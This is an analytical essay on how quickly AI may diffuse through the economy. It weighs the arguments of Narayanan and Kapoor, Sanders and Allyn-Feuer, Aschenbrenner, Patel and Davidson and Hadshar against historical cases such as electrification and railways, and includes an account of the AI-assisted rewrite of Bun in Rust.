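Grubler and colleagues also argue that most of the ten cases began late in the technology's life. Other countries had already been through the formative phase, the markets were fairly small, and the new product often fitted into an existing system. Denmark could switch quickly to power stations that also supply heat because it already had district heating pipes. Indonesia gave households free stoves and subsidised the gas. India tried many times to change household cooking fuel without a comparable result.

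To show how much the type of change matters, they compare the United States with the Soviet Union:

| Type of change | Δt, United States | Δt, Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 years | 13 years |
| Upgrading railway track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building up all transport networks together | 80 years | 80 years |

The Soviet figures should be much lower if state direction were enough to make deployment fast. The comparison is not exact, because the track upgrade was chemically treated sleepers in one country and electrification in the other, and Δt is relative to each country's own final level. Still, it suggests that a government that controls the whole economy can't easily shorten an eighty-year change to twenty years.

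Sovacool and his critics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. His cases are good evidence that a country can adopt a proven technology within about two decades when users gain from it or the state pays. They provide little evidence about how long a new technology takes to spread from its first market to the whole world, which is what his critics were measuring. France is the hardest case for the critics because its reactors were large and expensive. They attribute its speed to well-coordinated policy and classify the reactors as a new source of power feeding an existing grid.

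### Meeting one goal and changing an economy

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single government customer, and neither depended on many people and firms adopting a range of technologies. British and American researchers made this point in 2010, as Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports. Apollo put twelve people on the Moon and stopped in 1972. The first full-scale reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944, only 21 months after Fermi's experiment in Chicago, but it made plutonium for one buyer who didn't mind the cost. Selling electricity from a reactor was a different goal, which Shippingport did not reach until 1957.

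War production changed the whole US economy. At its height, the government was spending about two-fifths of national output on the war. It told factories what to make and bought everything they produced, and the car makers went back to cars as soon as the government stopped. By contrast, the transcontinental railway was only one route, although it cut the journey from New York to San Francisco from about a month to less than a week.

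China's high-speed lines now carry most of the country's rail passengers, so they have changed how a large population travels. China added them to a railway that already reached most cities.

The Railway Mania came closest to changing an economy through ordinary customers. Freight revenue rose from £1.4 million in 1843 to £7.7 million in 1852, when it overtook passenger revenue. But traffic at first grew more slowly than the track, so revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848 and did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. British GDP grew faster and more steadily after about 1850, but economists have argued ever since over how much of that growth came from the railways.

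## The argument that AI will spread over decades

Most of AI's effects depend on millions of firms, hospitals, schools and households choosing to use it and changing how they work, and nobody can order that the way the US Army ordered uranium plants. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore expect AI's large effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

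By "normal" they mean that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without escaping human control. They expect AI to become far more capable than it is today, and they think the delay between capability and effect would remain even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI methods, AI applications and adoption are separate stages, and each has its own speed limits.
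2. Adoption moves at the speed at which people and institutions change.
3. Where errors are costly, safety limits how quickly anyone can use AI.
4. Further progress in applications depends on experience in use, which takes time to gather.

They conclude that transformative effects will take decades. They call this the median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

### From a model to a product

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Grubler, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. They count a large language model as an invention and a product that uses it as an innovation. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use an AI code editor as an example. The language model comes first, then the editor, then people who make simple apps with it.

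Narayanan and Kapoor think people mistake progress in methods for progress in applications because they rely on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models retrieve well. Much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing a filing, has no single correct answer, and tasks that are easier to grade usually resemble professional work less.

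Edison's lamp supports this premise, since it worked before customers had any way to power it. But Edison opened a power station within three years, so his case doesn't show that the stages take long. The claim that AI will take decades to spread therefore depends on the argument's other premises.

### How fast people and firms change

A company can release an AI product to everyone at once, but users still need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of work hours. Organisations also have to change their procedures, and legislators sometimes have to change laws.

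Their historical evidence is Paul David's account of factory electrification. In their summary, the productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line, reorganise the work, and hire and train people differently.

Electrification supports this premise only in part. The large gain came late, and Devine's evidence links it to new factory layouts. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that owners found no substantial efficiency gains before the redesign, but many of the manufacturers in Crocker's 1901 reports had already raised output substantially. Owners also waited because their steam engines still worked and power was expensive. Where power was already cheap, Fiszbein and colleagues found gains much sooner.

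So the forty years include delays that had little to do with how fast people and organisations change. AT&T's switchboards fit the premise better, because the company had a working switch and still had to reorganise its business around it.

### Point solutions and system solutions

In *Power and Prediction* (2022), University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb explain why some uses of a technology spread much faster than others. They define a *point solution* as an improvement that a firm can adopt without changing the system around it. A *system solution* works only if the firm also changes other procedures that depend on the one being improved.

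Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor was a point solution, while redesigning the factory around many motors was a system solution. Agrawal and his co-authors treat AI as a cheap way to make predictions, and a point solution for AI might be software that spots fraudulent payments. A bank already has staff who investigate suspicious payments, so it can use better warnings immediately.

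Airports are one of their examples of a system. Travellers arrive early because they can't predict traffic and queues, so airports have built shops and lounges for waiting travellers. AI that reliably predicted when each traveller should leave home would remove much of the need for them. Airports would then have to find other income and other uses for the space.

This distinction makes the second premise more precise. It implies that the same technology can spread at two speeds, with point solutions arriving in years and system solutions in decades. It also fits earlier cases, since hybrid corn was a point solution and the telephone dial was part of a system solution. But an analyst can always label a slow case a system solution afterwards. Testing the idea would require classifying the uses of AI before measuring how fast they spread.

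New firms may not need to convert an old system. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk suggested that companies founded around AI could be much better at replacing human judgement than existing ones. Narayanan treated this mainly as a dispute about how far the change will go, but it also affects how fast AI spreads. Electric utilities had more success with firms that were putting up new buildings, and small new telephone companies automated before AT&T did. How much new firms speed up the spread of AI depends on how quickly they take business from old ones.

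### Where errors are costly

The third premise is based on earlier work in which Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the design behind large language models.

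Complex models are harder to check before use. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem. Regulators also slow the adoption of such tools. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

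Nuclear power is a better precedent for this premise than factory electrification, which offers little evidence for it. American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident took about twice as long to build as earlier ones.

Companies have also deployed dangerous technologies before making them safe. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation as industries where competitors cut corners on safety until governments intervened. They use the list to show that regulation works, but it also shows that danger alone doesn't slow deployment. The third premise therefore depends on what governments and courts do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and write that societies "can and must regulate" new high-stakes uses.

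The premise doesn't cover people who want to cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can strengthen their protections in time.

### Learning from use

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better software, but the process took more than twenty years because developers had to limit each round of real driving for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable applications to develop more like the cars. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, and privacy rules limit what it can share. New medical knowledge needs trials on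 people, which can take 10 to 15 years. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind slow forecasts, asks in its subtitle whether human-level AI can be developed in an ivory tower at all.

In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reported his team's tests of models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

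The difference matters because two AI agents can both score 70 percent and differ greatly in value. If one always completes 70 of 100 kinds of task and always fails at the rest, a firm can hand those 70 over to it. If the other fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every kind, an employee has to check everything it does.

This premise relies on learning by experience, and electrification supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Toolmakers needed many years to redesign their machines so that each could have its own motor. But some industries learn much faster than others. Solar manufacturers, for example, learned much faster than reactor builders.

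A developer can send an improved AI model to every user at once, but what one hospital learns about fitting AI into its wards may not help the next hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor think each organisation may have to learn separately how to use AI for complex tasks. New products create new uses, and experience with those uses leads to better products, so a delay in either product development or use slows the other.

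### The slowest step sets the pace

Economists make a related argument from bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth can stay limited even after machines take over most tasks, if the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. The same logic applies to one process inside a firm. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by this factor:

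speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a process takes ten days and AI does half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes half a day, and the whole process takes 5.5 days, so it is about 1.8 times faster. If AI did its half instantly, the process would still take five days.

Narayanan applies this reasoning to software engineering, which he divides roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for the result. If AI makes only the coding ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.4 times faster. He thinks the other two parts are growing as coding gets cheaper. If each grows by a fifth, the job becomes only 1.2 times faster. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor add that software has very few regulatory barriers, so they expect workers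 in most other professions to be even better protected from sudden layoffs.

Group drive had the same limit in 1890s factories because it mainly saved coal, which was a small part of total cost.

The blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argues that AI's potential to improve itself does not mean it will be adopted quickly.

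The result depends heavily on p, the share of the process that AI can do. If AI does its share ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1.8 times faster when that share is half, 5.3 times faster when it is 90 percent, and 9.2 times faster when it is 99 percent. Mounk asked why AI agents should not learn to choose problems and test code within three, five or ten years, which would raise p. Narayanan answered that somebody has to be accountable for the result, which is partly a claim about what employers and courts will accept.

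The formula also leaves out time. It gives the most a firm can gain from speeding up part of its work, but the firm could make that gain in one year or in thirty. Bottlenecks are therefore better evidence that AI's early effects will be modest than that its later effects will take decades.

### Clarifications and revisions since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) answers readers who took "normal" to mean unimportant or predictable. They wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving.

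Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished deployment, which means making a capability available, from diffusion. AI companies can now deploy almost instantly, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that this has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". They had first attributed the common feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but now thought it had a real cause. When the internet arrived, people could wait for computers to get cheaper, whereas with AI they have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it.

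Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has changed more. In the 2025 guide they said researchers were nowhere close to it, but admitted that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan called it achievable in the laboratory. He argued that it would still not immediately put people out of work, because the remaining obstacles, such as regulation and unwritten knowledge, lie outside the laboratory. But he also said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps from recursive self-improvement.

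He also said in that keynote that the economic effects might take "a couple of decades". He thinks today's models could transform the economy over that period without getting any better.

### Ten probabilities multiplied

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer reached a slow forecast in a different way. Their paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) was an entry in a forecasting contest. They defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten things that all had to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

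| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands chip production and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% |
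| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent.

By late 2026 the first step looked more likely than it had in 2023, since AI systems had improved greatly, though they still fell short of doing nearly all valuable work. Progress on the second was less visible. Narayanan argued in his keynote that current systems can't improve how they represent a problem while working on it, as people do when they sleep on it. AI had become very cheap for many tasks it could do, but nobody yet knew what it would cost to use AI for the tasks it could not do. Companies were building chips and data centres very quickly, but cheap robots that could do most manual work were still far off. None of the five possible derailments had stopped progress, but only about three of the twenty years had passed.

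This record doesn't refute the forecast, which allowed for a good deal of progress. If both software steps were already certain and the other estimates stayed the same, the product would be only 1.7 percent. If the cost step were certain too, the product would be about 10 percent. The cost step therefore lowers the result more than any other step. The robot and chip steps together lower the result by a factor of about 3.6, and the five possible derailments lower it by a factor of about 2.7.

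Multiplying so many probabilities also magnifies small errors in the same direction. If each of the first five estimates were 50 percent higher, the product would be 3 percent, more than seven times the original. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer rightly made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, but such conditions are hard to imagine fully. For example, in a world with cheap AI that learns faster than people, engineers would have a great deal of help with robots and chip factories.

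The estimate of less than 1 percent applies only to transformative AGI as Sanders and Allyn-Feuer define it. AI could fall short of that definition and still change most office work by 2043.

### Whether the slow cases were hand-picked

Someone can support a slow forecast by choosing electricity as the precedent, or a fast one by choosing antibiotics. The diffusion times in Grubler's collection vary so widely that an analyst can find cases to support almost any forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor name electricity, computers and the internet as technologies that took decades to spread, but describe only electricity in any detail.

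They reply that AI is a general-purpose technology and should be compared with others of that kind. This reasonably excludes antibiotics, which needed few complements. But there are few general-purpose technologies, scholars disagree about which technologies qualify, and their histories differ. Steam, for example, never produced a sudden surge in productivity, and electrification produced a much smaller surge in Britain than in the United States.

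David himself warned against using the dynamo's adoption curve to forecast the spread of computers, and the same warning applies to AI. A few cases can make "decades" a sensible first guess, but they can't show whether AI will take fifteen years to spread or fifty.

### Software doesn't need line shafts

AI software reaches users through existing networks and computers, whereas factory owners had to scrap steam engines to try electricity. If physical equipment caused most of the delay in electrification, that delay is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. The early gains near hydroelectric plants suggest that equipment and electricity prices mattered a great deal.

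Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access was only one of several obstacles. The slow spread of postage stamps is consistent with that. They also point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious.

How much time software saves depends on whether the old delays came one after another or overlapped. Suppose a technology's infrastructure takes 30 years to build and its users take 25 years to learn to work with it. If the learning starts only when the infrastructure is finished, the process takes 55 years, and eliminating construction cuts it to 25. If both start together, the process takes 30 years, and eliminating construction saves only five. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the internet, the delays overlapped, because people practised at work or at a friend's house while computers and connections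 got cheaper.

Factory electrification had some of both. Owners tried out layouts with group drive while power was still expensive, but most could not learn much about unit drive before they could afford it. So "slightly faster" may be right if AI spreads the way the internet did and too cautious if AI spreads the way factory electrification did. It would also be too cautious if AI can do much of its own integration.

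### How long "decades" is

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is hard to test because it has no end date. When critics asked them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, they declined, replying that such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence and that human choices could still lead to very different futures. They also conceded that many readers would find their core thesis almost tautological, because its main claim is that technologies affect society through a long chain of causes.

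"AI as Normal Technology" makes some definite predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But these predictions concern what AI can do, so they could fail even if AI spread slowly.

Other critics object to the word "normal". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the word doesn't fit a process that ends, after a few decades, with machines able to replace people in much of what they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns that AI may be very different from "normal" technology and says that better governance and progress on alignment are urgent. If these critics are right, Narayanan and Kapoor could be correct about the speed and still mislead people about what to prepare for.

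The claim about speed could be tested by measuring use, such as the share of working hours in which people rely on AI. If that share follows a logistic curve with a diffusion time of 30 years, close to the rough estimate for electric drive in American factories, it takes five and a half years to grow from 10 to 20 percent of its final level. With a diffusion time of eight years, it takes a year and a half. A few years of good data could distinguish between the two diffusion times if forecasters agreed on the final level in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor have not named a final level, and without one, fast early growth could mean either that AI is spreading quickly or that it will stop spreading sooner.

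## The argument that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Some people expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, and they give three reasons. The first is that AI software reaches users over existing networks, on devices they already own. The second is that a sufficiently capable system could adapt itself to a firm, as a new employee does. The third is that AI that directed factories and robots could expand physical production faster than people ever have. The first reason concerns current AI, while the other two concern systems that don't exist yet.

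*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three events: a capability first exists, widely used products include it, and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The remaining dispute, which the review calls the "diffusion crux", is about how quickly AGI-level capabilities would transform the economy if they existed. Language models wrote most of the review's text under human direction, and it is more useful as a summary of the debate than as evidence for either side.

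In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. Respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap mostly shows how much the wording of a question can change a forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which could mislead readers into thinking that researchers expect a 69-year delay between the two.

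### Networks and devices already in place

Edison's crews had to dig up streets before customers could use electric lamps, but an AI company's customers already have computers, phones and internet connections. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses this point to dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of comparisons. It argues that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years, than like the personal computer, which was expensive. It also objects to measuring AI's spread by asking adults how often they use it, because such surveys miss companies whose software calls an AI model automatically.

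Both objections are reasonable. But people could start using a search engine without their employer reorganising anything, so these comparisons are better evidence about how fast people try a product than about how fast firms change around it. The essay itself concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

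AI also needs construction. Edison's station opened with far more capacity than its few customers could use. AI companies may instead have too few data centres to serve customers who are already connected.

Answering occasional chatbot questions takes little equipment per user, but replacing a large part of the workforce would take a great deal. Suppose an AI system that does one person's job uses a kilowatt of power continuously, roughly as much as one powerful AI chip and its cooling. A hundred million such systems would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of the average output of all American power stations. If better software cut the equipment per job by nine-tenths, they would need only 10 gigawatts. Nobody knows how much equipment each job will need, or therefore how much would have to be built first.

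Even people who expect very fast progress have forecast construction on this scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2030 the largest cluster of AI chips might need about 100 gigawatts. Anyone making such a forecast has to allow for the time it takes to build power stations and transmission lines.

Still, construction slows AI less than it slowed factory electrification. Each factory owner had to buy motors, whereas one data centre can serve customers in many countries. Developers can also put a data centre where power is available and officials are helpful, but a power line may have to run between two fixed points. A shortage of data centres limits total AI use, but a firm can try AI without building anything.

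Two observations would count against the argument from existing networks. If AI companies had to ration use because they lacked data centres, construction would be limiting how fast AI spreads. The investment firm Sequoia (2025) suggested treating it as a warning sign if large technology companies store new AI chips in warehouses instead of installing them. If AI companies had spare capacity and other firms still made little use of it, access would not have been the main obstacle, and easy access would not make AI spread much faster than earlier technologies did.

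### AI as a new employee

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument from networks by saying that firms still have to change how they work. Aschenbrenner argues that a good enough AI system would spare firms most of those changes. He predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company much as a person working from home would. It would get an account, read the documents, use the same software as everyone else and ask colleagues when something was unclear.

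Aschenbrenner argued that weaker models need a lot of tedious work before they are very useful, because firms have to build software and procedures around them. He thought the drop-in worker, which needs no such work, might arrive before firms had finished. Suppose a firm needs five years to reorganise around today's models, but the drop-in worker arrives in three. The firm gains little for three years and then a great deal at once, and it may even do better to wait. If he is right, adoption should be slow until the drop-in worker arrives, which makes his argument hard to test in advance.

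In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says that blaming slow diffusion for AI's limited use outside coding is "cope". He thinks the models lack abilities that most jobs require, above all the ability to learn on the job.

Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a standard image problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. He argues that nobody will pay to train a model separately for each one, whereas a human assistant can learn from a few corrections.

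Patel argues that an AI system that could learn like that would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's files in minutes and use what other copies of itself had learned there. Employers also take a risk with every new person they hire, but they could make more copies of an AI system that had already worked well. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says that AGI could do the same.

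Patel cites AI companies' low revenue as evidence that current models lack these abilities. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms should be willing to spend trillions on AI that could do their work. He put the AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages, which would be only a few billion dollars. The leading companies were already taking in tens of billions, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude.

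A thousandfold gap is still enormous, but we can't infer from it which explanation is right, because slow adoption would also keep revenue low, and competition could too. If rival companies sell an hour of AI work for 50 cents and it replaces an hour of human work that cost $50, their revenue is 1 percent of the wages they replace. Patel himself expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce.

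Patel and Narayanan both expect AI's economic effects to stay limited for some years, but for different reasons. Patel thinks AI may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, and he expects AGI within a decade or two. He expects such a system to spread through the economy very quickly once it exists, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the old obstacles to remain.

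The comparison with immigrants supports Patel's argument less than it seems to. Immigrants can face delays before working in their profession. A foreign surgeon, for example, may have to requalify before operating. Immigrants can also sign contracts, hold licences and be sued, whereas an AI system would need a person or company to do those things on its behalf. No country has doubled its workforce through immigration in a single year, so immigration gives little evidence about what would happen if AI workers arrived in such numbers.

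A drop-in AI worker also resembles the single large electric motor that drove a factory's old shafts and belts. Such a motor was quick to install but brought few of the gains of a redesigned factory. It saved on energy, which was a tiny part of a factory's costs, whereas a drop-in worker would save on wages, which are a large share of costs in most office work. Cheap AI workers could therefore have large effects even if firms changed nothing else.

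### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

One recent project shows how quickly AI can replace an old system when conditions are good. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in memory handling kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, has a compiler that rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust by hand.

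In May 2026, Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun in Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to about 64 copies of Claude in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version and at least two others checked it for faults. Within minutes, some copies were interfering with each other's unsaved work, so Sumner had to change their instructions.

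The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. None of the translated code ran at first. Claude fixed some 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours and spent most of the remaining time on failed tests. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner later counted 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed.

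Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a then-unreleased version of Claude. Nobody tried a rewrite by hand, so his estimate for one is untested. But Anthropic now uses the rewritten version in Claude Code, its programming tool, and the programmer Simon Willison found it in the copy on his computer (Willison, 2026).

Sumner writes that he would never have done the rewrite by hand, because his team would have had to stop improving Bun for a year. Realistically, they would have kept the old code and continued fixing its bugs. Factory owners faced the same choice with their steam engines. The old code was sunk capital, and AI made it worth replacing by reducing the work needed to do so. Many firms run on old software that they can't afford to rewrite, so AI could remove one cause of slow adoption.

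Few conversions have such good conditions, though. Bun already had tests with about a million checks, and because these were written in another language, they also worked on the Rust version. Claude could use them to check that its code behaved correctly without asking anyone. Bun's users didn't have to learn anything new, and no other firm or regulator had to agree, since one company owned Bun, the AI model and a major product that depended on both.

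Releasing the code took longer than rewriting it. Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. On 19 July, 66 days after the merge, other users could still get it only as an experimental build, as Willison noted. If a rewrite by hand had taken a year and then needed the same 66 days, AI would have cut the total from 431 days to 77. That makes the whole process at most 5.6 times faster, even though the rewriting was about 33 times faster.

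### What a capable worker can't change alone

Sumner could merge the code himself, but an integral task usually also involves customers, regulators and other firms. Even a brilliant engineer at AT&T could not have approved the new telephone rates, and one at a Southern railroad could not have changed the track gauge of neighbouring railroads.

Suppose that a hospital wants AI to handle its bills from start to finish, and that this requires five other organisations, such as insurers and regulators, to change their procedures. If each has an 80 percent chance of doing so within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 33 percent. An AI system that finished the hospital's part in an afternoon would not raise that chance.

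*Lab vs. Life* suggests two replies that supporters of fast timelines might make. The first is that AI may adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure the job. In the hospital's case, an AI system might fill in the insurers' existing forms and call their staff, so that nobody else had to change anything. This could remove much of the delay, although the slow parts of the old process would remain.

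The other reply is that early adopters could outcompete everyone else. They might be start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. Competition also takes time, but perhaps not decades. If firms built around AI had 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in less than six years. That growth would be exceptionally fast for most industries. It would also require customers to be free to switch, but patients often can't choose another hospital and taxpayers can't choose another tax office.

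Sarma and colleagues think the dispute about diffusion may be hard to settle gradually. Supporters of fast diffusion make claims about systems much better than today's, so they can dismiss almost any current figure as irrelevant. But some evidence could come sooner. Patel's explanation for slow adoption would look wrong if new firms used a model for most of their work while old firms in the same industry hardly used it, because the model would clearly have the necessary abilities. The integration argument as a whole would fail if AI systems could learn unfamiliar jobs as well as new employees, at lower cost, and most firms still took decades to use them.

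### Factories that build factories

Even a perfect remote worker can't lay bricks. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note that they describe as rough, ask how fast physical production could grow if AI directed it. They expect this growth to begin after AI has automated most mental work, and to go through three stages:

| Stage | What changes | Estimated speed |
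|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI watches workers through cameras and other sensors, advises them and plans whole factories | A single rise in output of about 10 times |
| Autonomous robot factories | Machines do all physical work, including making more machines | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build a wide range of objects | Doubling in days or weeks at the limit |

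The tenfold rise combines three guesses. Better-directed workers would produce twice as much, better-run organisations would produce three times as much, and people who lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. These multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. If each factor were only 1.5, output would rise 3.4 times. David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar assume the best workers are only moderately better than average. He thinks some may be many times better, in which case AI direction could achieve more.

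One of two estimates of the first doubling time in the second stage is based on American manufacturing. American manufacturers produce value each year worth about half of their buildings and equipment, so if they made only more buildings and equipment, they could double their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000, and one that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would cover its cost in five months. Allowing for the new factories so many robots would require raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and replacing expensive human expertise with AI lowers it to about a year.

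Production would then speed up, because robots get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them. If T is the first doubling time and it takes n doublings to halve the cost of a robot, the first n doublings take nT years, the next n take half as long, and so on:

nT + nT/2 + nT/4 + … = 2nT

If the first doubling takes T years and the doubling time halves after every n doublings, growth would in theory become unlimited after 2nT years. In practice, it would reach the limits of energy or materials before then. Davidson and Hadshar think n is between 1 and 5. A value of 3 corresponds to a learning rate of about 21 percent, close to that of solar panels. With that value and a first doubling time of one year, the total is six years.

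The total varies widely across the note's own range of estimates. The main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but an appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". If T is 1 and n is 1, the total is two years. If T is 3 and n is 5, it is thirty. If robots became more expensive with experience, as American nuclear reactors did, growth would not accelerate at all.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a similar course of events, with dates. In one of its two endings, the leading AI company starts buying car factories in early 2028 and converting them to make robots. *AI 2027* notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. It projects a million a month by mid-2028. The robots help to build better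 factories, which make better robots. Governments set up special economic zones where the usual permits don't apply.

The scenario compares this to the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, but expects it to go faster because superintelligent AI would plan everything. The war shows that car makers can switch to very different products within a few years. But even with a guaranteed buyer and a tested design, Ford's bomber plant took about three years to reach its production target. AI might avoid some of the plant's delays, since robots that share software don't need individual training, but it would still have to wait for new machine tools to be built.

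### Energy, materials and the first machines

Davidson and Hadshar accept that the start would be slow. Copying software takes almost no time, but they expect that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after somebody had perfected one. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

They are less worried about raw materials. They argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. But economies that grew by a few percent a year had decades to do this. An industry that doubled every year would need to open a new mine within a year for every mine it already had, and double its power stations, ports and roads. Production depends on all of these as well as on manufacturers' own buildings and equipment. If the total were worth three years of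 output, doubling it would take three years even if nobody consumed anything.

The note acknowledges a related weakness. If one essential kind of equipment is much harder to make than the rest, it could hold back all the others. AI might find a way around such a bottleneck, which Hughes would have called a reverse salient.

Permits are a different kind of limit, because governments can remove them. Faster robots would have done little to speed up SunZia, which spent most of its twenty years waiting to start construction. *AI 2027* deals with permits through its economic zones, so its timetable is partly a political forecast. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage at this stage, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial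 dominance.

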